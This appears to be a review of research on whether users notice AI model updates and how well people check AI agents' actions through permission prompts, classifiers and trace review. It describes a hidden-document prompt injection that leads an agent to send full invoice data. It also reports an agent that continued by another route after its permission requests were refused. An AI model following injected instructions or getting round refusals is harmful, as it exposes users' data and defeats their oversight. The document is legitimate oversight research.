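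Seven of the ten users generally preferred the new model. Users chose the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Some liked the new model's shorter lists, because hundreds of faces were too many to look through. One preferred the old model partly because a match might be far down the page. Another noticed little difference between the models. One user also found a case where the old model ranked a match second and the new one missed it altogether, which is the kind of new error that lowers compatibility.

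The users developed folk theories, or informal explanations of how the system worked, that often conflicted. One believed that the new model focused on facial hair, another that it focused on the eyes and nose, and a third that it looked at hairstyle first. Two users thought that the old model paid special attention to headgear. One suspected that the new model was reading words on the photographs. Users even disagreed about speed. Two thought the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to return results. One of these users said the old model felt slower because it produced so many more faces.

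The diary study had only ten participants, so it cannot show how common such beliefs are, but it does show that a "new" label can leave experienced users with conflicting ideas about what has changed. A wrong theory may do little harm with a search tool, because the user still looks at each face, but it matters more when it determines which results a user stops checking.

### Changed explanations and update notices

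In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) told participants about an update and tested how they reacted when the AI began to give different reasons for its advice. In the first experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. For each mushroom, the AI made a prediction and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it, such as the texture of the cap and the spacing of the gills.

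After participants had judged 15 mushrooms, the researchers told them that the AI was updating, and they judged 15 more. Every group received the same predictions but saw different features highlighted. One group saw the features that the old model would have highlighted. For a second group, about half of the highlighted features changed, and for a third, nearly all did. The analysis covered 361 participants.

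Groups that saw different features tended to report a larger change in the explanations, but the effect was small and statistically uncertain for the group whose explanations had changed most. The changes had no detectable effect on how often participants followed the AI's advice or how much they said they trusted it.

After the first 15 mushrooms, only 98 of the 361 participants correctly answered all three questions about the old model's reasoning. The others had no complete mental model that the update could make outdated. Among the 98, those who perceived a bigger change in the explanations were more likely to think the AI had become more accurate, and those who thought so trusted it more. They had no feedback on whether any prediction was right, so the changed explanations gave them no good reason to think the AI had improved.

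Wang and Yin repeated the experiment with loan applications, a subject on which people have stronger opinions. Participants trusted the AI more when an update moved its explanations towards features that people consider sensible, such as income and credit score, and less when it moved them towards odd ones, such as the month in which the loan was issued. Wang and Yin again found no reliable effect on how often participants followed the AI's advice. Measuring only trust would therefore have shown a reaction to the update that did not reliably appear in participants' decisions.

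A 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves found that merely telling users about a model update could help repair their trust after the AI had made mistakes, as Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat report in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025). This is useful if the update has fixed the fault, but otherwise the notice encourages people to rely on a system that will fail again.

Knowing about a new model may also prompt people to experiment. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Its findings suggest that switching models may restart the exploration typical of new users. But these people chose to switch, and a silent update gives users no such reason to test the tool again.

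### Can people tell language models apart?

In the closest equivalent of the face-recognition experiment, researchers would replace one language model with another while a person was working, then ask the person whether anything had changed. No one appears to have published such a test. The evidence comes from blind ratings, repeated measurements and studies of chatbot conversations.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) investigated whether people see a decline in models that have not changed. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. A visitor can choose the better answer, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. The researchers selected 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models with fixed versions.

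For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both years, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers had higher standards than earlier newcomers. The increase persisted when the researchers accounted for the difficulty and language of the questions and for changes to the website. They attribute it to voters either expecting more or examining the answers more closely.

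Improvement can also be hard to see. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was almost the same, at 20.6% compared with 19.4%, because users' standards had risen along with the models.

When voters did choose between two answers in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Users of an AI product can rarely make such a direct comparison because the old version is usually gone, so they have to compare today's answer with their memory of earlier ones. The voters were not trying to detect updates, and people who visit a model-comparison site may be unusually demanding. Even so, the votes show that a growing feeling that an assistant has become worse is weak evidence that it has changed.

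Sometimes the assistant does change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) recorded daily answers from several chatbots, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 usually gave January as the end of its training knowledge, but on six days in September it gave August. On those days its comments were also about 16% longer on average, and it rated political reforms differently. A model's statements about its own training are unreliable, but the date changed together with the comment length and the ratings, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

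The study concludes that users of the chat interface could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself. The researchers found it because they had asked the model the same questions every day. Someone asking different questions for work would have had trouble recognising slightly longer comments as a sign that the model had changed.

People can also underestimate how much an AI changes during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants discussed their opinions with a chatbot whose stated position moved towards theirs. They noticed the gap closing, but reported a much smaller movement than the researchers measured. Participants with a personalised chatbot and those with a standard one also gave similar ratings for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Each person used only one version, so the ratings don't show whether people could tell the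 two apart side by side.

After OpenAI released GPT-5, a popular website let people compare its answers with GPT-4o's side by side. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, visitors voted for the answer they preferred in each unlabelled pair, then learnt which model they had favoured. Participants were self-selected, and their votes don't show whether they could recognise either model, because a visitor could consistently prefer one without knowing which it was.

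Automated tests have done much better than people at identifying models. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a program that compares a model's one-word answers with stored profiles of known models. Given ten models under code names, it identified all ten from about 95 questions and eight from the best 20, with two answers to each question. It does better than a person largely because it asks the same questions each time and keeps a record.

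Fixed questions can reveal changes in quality too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models as essay graders across five version changes, and each change made the grading noticeably harsher or more lenient. The updates' effects varied in direction even within one family of models. For example, agreement in scoring improved from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but worsened from 4.5 to 4.6, so a teacher who had adjusted to one update could not assume the next would continue the trend. During the study, the provider also restricted access to one of the models, and the fixed test questions exposed this within hours.

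### Judging an updated agent

Of these experiments, the one by Solomon and colleagues is the most similar to supervising an agent, because participants watched an agent act and then decided whether to accept a new version. The agent moved around a small grid, earning points for blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and each step. In each of five rounds, the 280 participants corrected moves they disagreed with, and the researchers then selected an updated agent that best matched the corrections. Participants knew that the updated agent could still be worse overall.

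One group received only a text notice of each update, which took effect automatically. The other groups saw the old and new agents play side by side and could reject the update. Depending on the group, the demonstration used the grid on which participants had just made corrections, a random grid, or the grid on which the two agents' scores differed most.

Demonstrations on the same grid were good at showing whether the update had solved the immediate problem but poor at revealing harm elsewhere. When an update lowered the agent's average score across 18 grids, participants who had watched the same grid correctly rejected it 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who had watched the most revealing grid. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking users whether a demonstration helped would not have identified the better one.

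In the group that received automatic updates, 74% of the updates improved the agent on the grid that participants had just corrected, but only 65% improved its average score across all 18 grids. A user who tests a new version on one familiar task may therefore see a real improvement but misjudge how the agent behaves on other tasks. The experiment cannot show whether a text notice alone would have helped people judge an update, because the group that received a notice could not refuse the update.

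The grid is still much simpler than the work people give to AI agents. Its agents had only four possible actions, a visible score and no access to anyone's files. Participants could also replay the old version, which users of a commercial product often cannot do.

None of these experiments changed an agent's permissions, so their results apply more readily to updates that replace or retune a model than to updates that change a permission default. Users can detect a replaced or retuned model, like those in the face-recognition study, only through its output, which already varies from task to task. A new permission default can be easier to notice. Someone who used to answer dozens of permission prompts a day would probably notice when they stopped, even without reading an announcement, but someone who saw one prompt a week could easily assume the agent hadn't needed to ask.

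## Experiments on how well people check an agent's actions

Other researchers have tested whether people catch an AI system's bad actions when the system stays the same. Their results show how well people supervise a tool before an update makes their knowledge of it outdated and the job harder.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic reported the largest of these tests when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

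Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed. These figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

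Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped on its own.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, a drop that may reflect approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Some testers may also have grown tired and stopped reading, while others may have concluded, after 50 harmless requests, that the next one would be harmless too.

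Fatigue during the session explains little of the result. If testers had refused 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still let about 870 through. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, which a short session would not reveal. But most of them missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts that day, so reducing the number of prompts would probably not have made them good reviewers.

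Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify its new default, so it had an interest in finding a wide gap. The setting may have widened the gap, because the testers worked in an artificial project where a destructive command could not harm them, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this test. This makes the 89% hard to judge, because a reviewer can stop most dangerous commands by refusing a lot of commands. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and developers also approve nearly every prompt in real use.

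### Letting users write the rules

People might supervise better if they made their decisions before the agent interrupted them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions on a day of errands and travel. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

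Participants used one of three permission designs:

- **Approval of each action:** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review:** a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant. The ten included all seven overreach actions.
- **Own rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions that fitted no category ran automatically.

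| | Approval of each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the action and the order of actions, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between own rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had assigned some late recruits to the rules group to even out the group sizes, but among people assigned at random, the gap between own rules and approving each action was no smaller, at 25 points.

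The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision until the agent was about to act. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Even for private information, where every action that day was overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked. Of the 245 overreach actions in total, 148 went ahead. Participants approved 133 of those when prompted, and only 15 ran under a "do it automatically" rule.

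People in the rules group approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. If they had refused such requests as often as the other group did, their rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as asking about every action. Yan's data cannot show why they approved more. They took slightly longer to answer, about nine seconds per prompt compared with eight, although the other group's average includes trivial requests. Part of the gap may arise because the strictest people had already chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but this does not explain all of it. In the rules group, 31 of 35 people saw the request to add travel insurance, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had seen it and refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% in the other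 group.

An approval in this study was not always a mistake. Yan defined overreach by what the task required, and a user may be happy to accept something they did not ask for. The approval rates differ a great deal by action:

| Overreach action the participant was asked about | Approval of each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
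| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The call to the airport seems harmless, and nearly everyone allowed it. If it is excluded, people who approved each action blocked about 68% of the overreach instead of 60%. Some participants also contradicted themselves, which is stronger evidence of a lapse. Before the task, Yan asked everyone what an assistant should be allowed to do. Participants in the rules group later approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions to which they had answered "never". Some may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

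Correct warnings were not enough in the model-review group either. The model flagged every overreach action, but users still approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also the airport ride that the user had requested.

All three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them, even though the rules group let more overreach through.

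### Why refusals were so much more common in Yan's study

People who approved each action in Yan's study refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Differences in how the two tests worked probably account for much of the gap. Based on severity alone, the dangerous commands should have been refused more often, because a destructive command is harder to accept than a $12 insurance policy.

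Yan's instructions told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant." Minutes earlier, participants had answered questions about whether an assistant should buy extras, publish updates or read private messages without being asked, the same kinds of overreach they were about to see. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had come for a coding study. Permission prompts interrupted their work, and nobody had told them that their answers mattered.

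The requests were also easier to understand. "Read your private messages" describes a consequence that anyone can judge, whereas a developer has to work out what a shell command would do before deciding whether to allow it.

Overreach was common in Yan's simulation, at seven of 18 requests, so someone who expected trouble soon found it. The whole set took less than two and a half minutes to answer. Anthropic, by contrast, planted one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare, as Bainbridge's point about vigilance would also suggest.

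Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, and the participants differed too, so it is unknown how much each difference affected the results. A developer in the middle of a real project is more like Anthropic's testers than Yan's participants, because the work comes first and dangerous requests are rare. Companies could write prompts as clearly as Yan did, but they could not show users bad requests as often, so Yan's 60% is probably higher than most products could achieve by rewording their prompts.

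### Checking work the agent has finished

Many supervisors review an agent's work only after it is done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and displays a trace of its steps. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

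In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, correct it or take over. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. In another task, the trace listed three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed it.

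Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so in the second study Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter forms: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the designs, but the participants' comments help to explain it. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the sequence of steps, which can be sensible even when the agent carries out one of them badly.

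The third study compared the original trace with a new display that combined it with the checklist. Each participant judged eight finished answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report make it possible to reconstruct the counts:

| | Original trace | New display |
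|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display, but they caught the same number of wrong answers as with the original trace. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, because two people rejected correct answers with the original trace and nobody did with the new display.

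The change in confidence may matter more. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one. That doubt could have led them to look again, or helped a colleague choose which answers to recheck. With the new display, the difference disappeared. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed, because a tick appeared whenever the agent's trace recorded a requirement as met, even if it was not.

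With 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough. The confidence interval for the time saved includes the possibility of no effect, and the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error barely excludes it. The setting was also more favourable than everyday use. Some participants repeated the agent's task themselves in the browser, and several said they would not make that effort outside a study.

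People check an agent's work more closely when it visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed its tests, and sometimes code with a defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants readily found the defects when the tests failed, but they often missed the hidden ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

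In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one regular AI user reported paying little attention to an agent's steps as long as the result worked. This habit is efficient when failures are obvious, but it gives little protection against overreach, because an agent may send a file to the wrong person without triggering an error message.

### Involving users in the plan

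A supervisor could also take part in the work from the start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, setting alarms and arranging a trip. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. For three of the tasks, the researchers chose plans they had judged imperfect.

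Participants took the opportunity to intervene. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene during the run, 114 changed at least one action. This did not make the agent reliably more successful:

| Share of runs with a correct result | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
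| Currency exchange, with a flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms, with a sound plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip, with a sound plan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing fixed a few runs of the currency task but introduced errors into some plans that had been correct. User involvement during the run helped with the trip task, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request and an attentive user could correct it. More than three-quarters of those runs still failed. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, so these success rates are a poor guide to how well agents perform today. People's reactions to a plausible but faulty plan are more likely to be similar with current agents.

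The currency task tested whether users could apply something they had been told about the agent. The agent carried out only one action for each main step of a plan, and this plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent skipped one of them. The tutorial had explained the rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step. Yet in the two groups that could edit the plan, only about one run in eight succeeded. Most participants had received the information they needed but did not use it, much like the pilots who failed to act on the autothrottle settings but could describe them afterward.

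He and colleagues also measured whether participants' trust was calibrated, meaning that they trusted good plans and distrusted poor ones. Their trust was calibrated about half the time, whether or not they could edit plans. For the three imperfect plans, the share of participants with calibrated trust ranged from 3% to 27% across tasks and groups.

The measure understates how well people did. It counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, although the agent completed that task correctly in 78% of runs with no human involvement. On a second measure, of trust in the agent's execution of the plan, people were right about 65% of the time. Being involved did not improve that figure either.

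Involvement did make participants less confident, and they found the work more demanding. The new display for Magentic-UI had the opposite effects, making checking easier and raising confidence. Changes in confidence did not match changes in success at finding errors in either case, so asking supervisors how sure they feel is a poor way to measure how well they are checking.

### Does better understanding produce better checking?

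*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI writing assistant better when they are taught how it works. The 48 participants, who knew little about such assistants, had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with one. Half first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, for example that a language model generates suggestions from the text so far and that the system then filters them. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

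The longer video improved understanding, measured by three questions about how the assistant worked. But the people who watched it produced letters with more errors, a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. A larger share of the suggestions they accepted contained mistakes, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

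Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. The mention of a filter could have contributed, since people may assume that a filter removes bad suggestions. Native language could also explain the result. Two-thirds of the group that saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on the acceptance of faulty suggestions, but a study of this size could miss one. In a pilot with eight people, the result had gone the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of those accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one.

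The video was also of limited use for the task, because knowing how a language model produces a sentence does not help anyone spot a misspelt word. Participants in both groups noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. The experiment is therefore evidence against the belief that explaining how a tool works will make people more careful. It is much weaker evidence about whether it helps to know where a tool fails, as it did in the Marvin game.

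People also seem to check better when they understand the particular action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless until one knows what came before. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv, then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, so a prompt that shows only the final step doesn't reveal that the file contains the full data.

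Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. They saw one of four approval screens. The simplest had a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third but connected the relevant steps in a single statement of what the action would do.

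| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

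From the simplest screen to the last, approvals of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points and approvals of legitimate ones by only six, so participants had become better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them was 7.9 points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the interval includes no effect. In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants still approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fuller screens.

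Hossain and colleagues did not plan their analysis in advance, and they tested each screen with only 20 users. Comprehension and good decisions rose together, but the extra facts may have caused both, so the result does not prove that better understanding led to better decisions. Careful review also took twice as long as review with the simplest screen. At 50 prompts a day, that would be about 28 minutes instead of 14, and a user who rarely meets a harmful request has little reason to keep taking that long.

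In these experiments, facts about the action at hand and experience of where a tool fails appear to help. The limited evidence so far suggests that a general account of how the tool works does not help, and familiarity may even do harm. In the study by He and colleagues, participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its execution was slightly less accurate. The correlation was weak (−0.195) and cannot show that experience was the cause.

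Just after an agent is updated, the kinds of knowledge that help its user are also the most likely to be wrong. General knowledge of how language models work changes far less between releases, but it seems to help least.

None of these experiments compared people with current knowledge of an agent to people with outdated knowledge. Researchers could do so by giving half of the participants a tool's July instructions and the other half its November instructions, then having everyone supervise the November version. They would also need to let participants leave the screen or do other work. Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues all showed participants a request and recorded the answer. Such tests cannot capture the failure of a user who walks away because Claude Code used to ask before changing a file, since that user may never see a request.

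## Interviews and field studies of what users believe about their agents

People who use an agent for their own work have to form beliefs about when it will check with them, what it can access and whether it has finished. Researchers have interviewed users about these beliefs and observed some of them forming. Most of the studies describe a tool at one point in time, so they show more about how beliefs form and where they are wrong than about how they become outdated.

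### People using an agent for the first time

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people, mostly frequent chatbot users who were new to agents. In an hour-long video session, each participant used Manus or OpenAI's Operator, commercial agents that can control a web browser, to attempt two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud, and the interviewer occasionally asked what they believed was happening and what they expected next.

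The researchers had chosen simple tasks, and participants generally completed them, but they ran into five barriers:

- Their mental models did not match what the agents did.
- The agents needed passwords and decisions from people who did not yet have a reason to trust them.
- The agents did not adapt to how involved each person wanted to be.
- Writing prompts and reading progress logs took a lot of effort.
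- The agents often failed to recognise that they were stuck or had done poor work.

Participants mostly learnt what an agent could do through trial and error, by seeing what it had done. One had expected to supply source material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Another came to think of the agent as something like an administrative assistant. Their understanding remained incomplete and tied to the task.

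The controls also confused people. Operator repeatedly prompted participants to "take over" its browser so that they could sign in to Google Slides. One thought this meant they had to make the slides themselves and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Manus accepts new instructions while it works and displays a message inviting them, but some participants missed the message and others worried that a new instruction would disrupt the task.

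Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message. Many users did not realise that anything had gone wrong, and a user who mistakes a failure for slow progress has no reason to step in. Others blamed their computer's security settings or themselves.

Participants still liked the agents. Average ratings on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task and product, and participants were charitable even when a task failed. Novelty may explain part of this, but the finding also means that a satisfied user may understand very little about the tool.

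### Prompt gambling

Shome and colleagues use the term "prompt gambling" for the hesitation people felt before sending a prompt. People hesitated because they could not tell how much work the prompt would set off and feared the agent would do too much.

Suppose someone wants to plan a trip to Lisbon by choosing flights, then a hotel, then things to see. They could type "find me flights to Lisbon in May" and save the rest for later, but the agent may treat the flights as the whole job. They could describe the entire trip, but the agent may then pick a hotel without asking whether they need one bed or two. A user can correct a chatbot's bad guess with one more message, but an agent can start a long run of searches and actions based on that guess before the user sees the mistake.

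Some participants entered only the first step and felt trapped when the agent treated it as the full task, while others included every detail they could think of. One participant said that the initial prompt had to be "perfect".

As people gain experience with an agent, they should have to guess less about how it will interpret a request. An update that changes the interpretation would make them guess again, and users who learn from outcomes would find out only after the agent had acted. The study did not test this because no participants returned for a second session with a newer version. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT's agent, so some of what users learnt about Operator's interface probably no longer applies.

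### Actions that users did not expect

People can also be wrong about what they have authorised. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent.

Students' trust in the agent depended on the task. They were comfortable letting it find a payment deadline or plan a schedule. When it wrote and sent an email to a professor, average trust fell to 3.10 on a five-point scale, and the wish to be asked first rose to 4.65. Students also felt what Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret" about actions they could not preview, even when they rated the result a success.

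The study attributes the drop in trust to actions that are irreversible and visible to other people. This is plausible, but the email task was the only one in which the agent acted outside the computer, so other features of that task could also explain the drop. The students' regret is better evidence about expectations, because they had handed over a task that included sending an email and still expected a chance to look at the email before it was sent.

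### What practitioners understand and what stays hidden

Professionals are more confident that they understand their agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns from the interviews. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, 24.3% that they partly understood, and 0.9% that they did not understand. Almost half of the interviewees, who could answer in their own words, described their understanding as partial or absent.

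The survey answers are hard to reconcile. Of the 115 respondents, 84 claimed full understanding and 72 doubted agents' reports of what they were doing, so at least 41 did both. Only 29 of the 107 people who answered a later question considered agents transparent, so at least 47 people claimed full understanding but did not see agents that way.

The interviews suggest an explanation. People who say they understand their agent may often mean that they understand what it shows them. Practitioners understood what they could inspect, such as changed files, logs and reasoning traces. They were much less sure how the agent decided what to do, when it would ask permission and where their data went. One said "you can't really perceive" the instructions given to sub-agents, the helpers that the main agent starts. Another found individual permission prompts clear but lost track of the agent after switching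 them off.

Practitioners mostly make up for what they don't know about an agent by checking its work afterwards. In the survey, 73.9% manually reviewed the agent's changes, 67.0% read its logs or reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check the work. But 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

One interviewee was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. This was not necessarily a breach, because an agent may legitimately look for a permitted alternative. Companies also adjust how agents respond to refusals, as Anthropic did when it changed what Claude Code tells its model after an automated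 refusal.

### Deciding on permissions with partial knowledge

Since they could not see everything, practitioners judged requests by how risky they looked and whether they fitted the task. The survey asked 107 people which requests they were more likely, less likely or never willing to grant:

| Response | Type of request or circumstance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
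| More likely to grant | The agent runs in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | The request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |

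An agent with read-only access can still read sensitive data if the folder contains passwords. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. That list only tells a version-control program which files to leave out of its records. A user with this belief may unknowingly let an agent send private data to an outside company.

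These boundaries also depend on the agent asking the user before it acts, which it often doesn't do in auto mode. To enforce a boundary in that mode, a user would have to write it into the settings beforehand, and only 50.5% of respondents said they constrained agents in advance.

Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the prompts began to look alike.

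Salerno and colleagues report no results about versions, updates or changed settings, and they mention that agents change quickly only among the study's limitations. Their findings on trust are still relevant, because users can keep trusting an agent after the model they based that trust on has been replaced. In the survey, 57.0% were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. Two interviewees linked their growing willingness to particular agents or models.

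### What people can report about themselves

Practitioners who say they read permission requests carefully may believe it and be wrong. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analysed developers' activity logs, found a similar gap between how developers thought their work had changed and what they did. It attributes the gap to ordinary limits on how well people can assess their own past behaviour, and these limits would also apply to people using agents.

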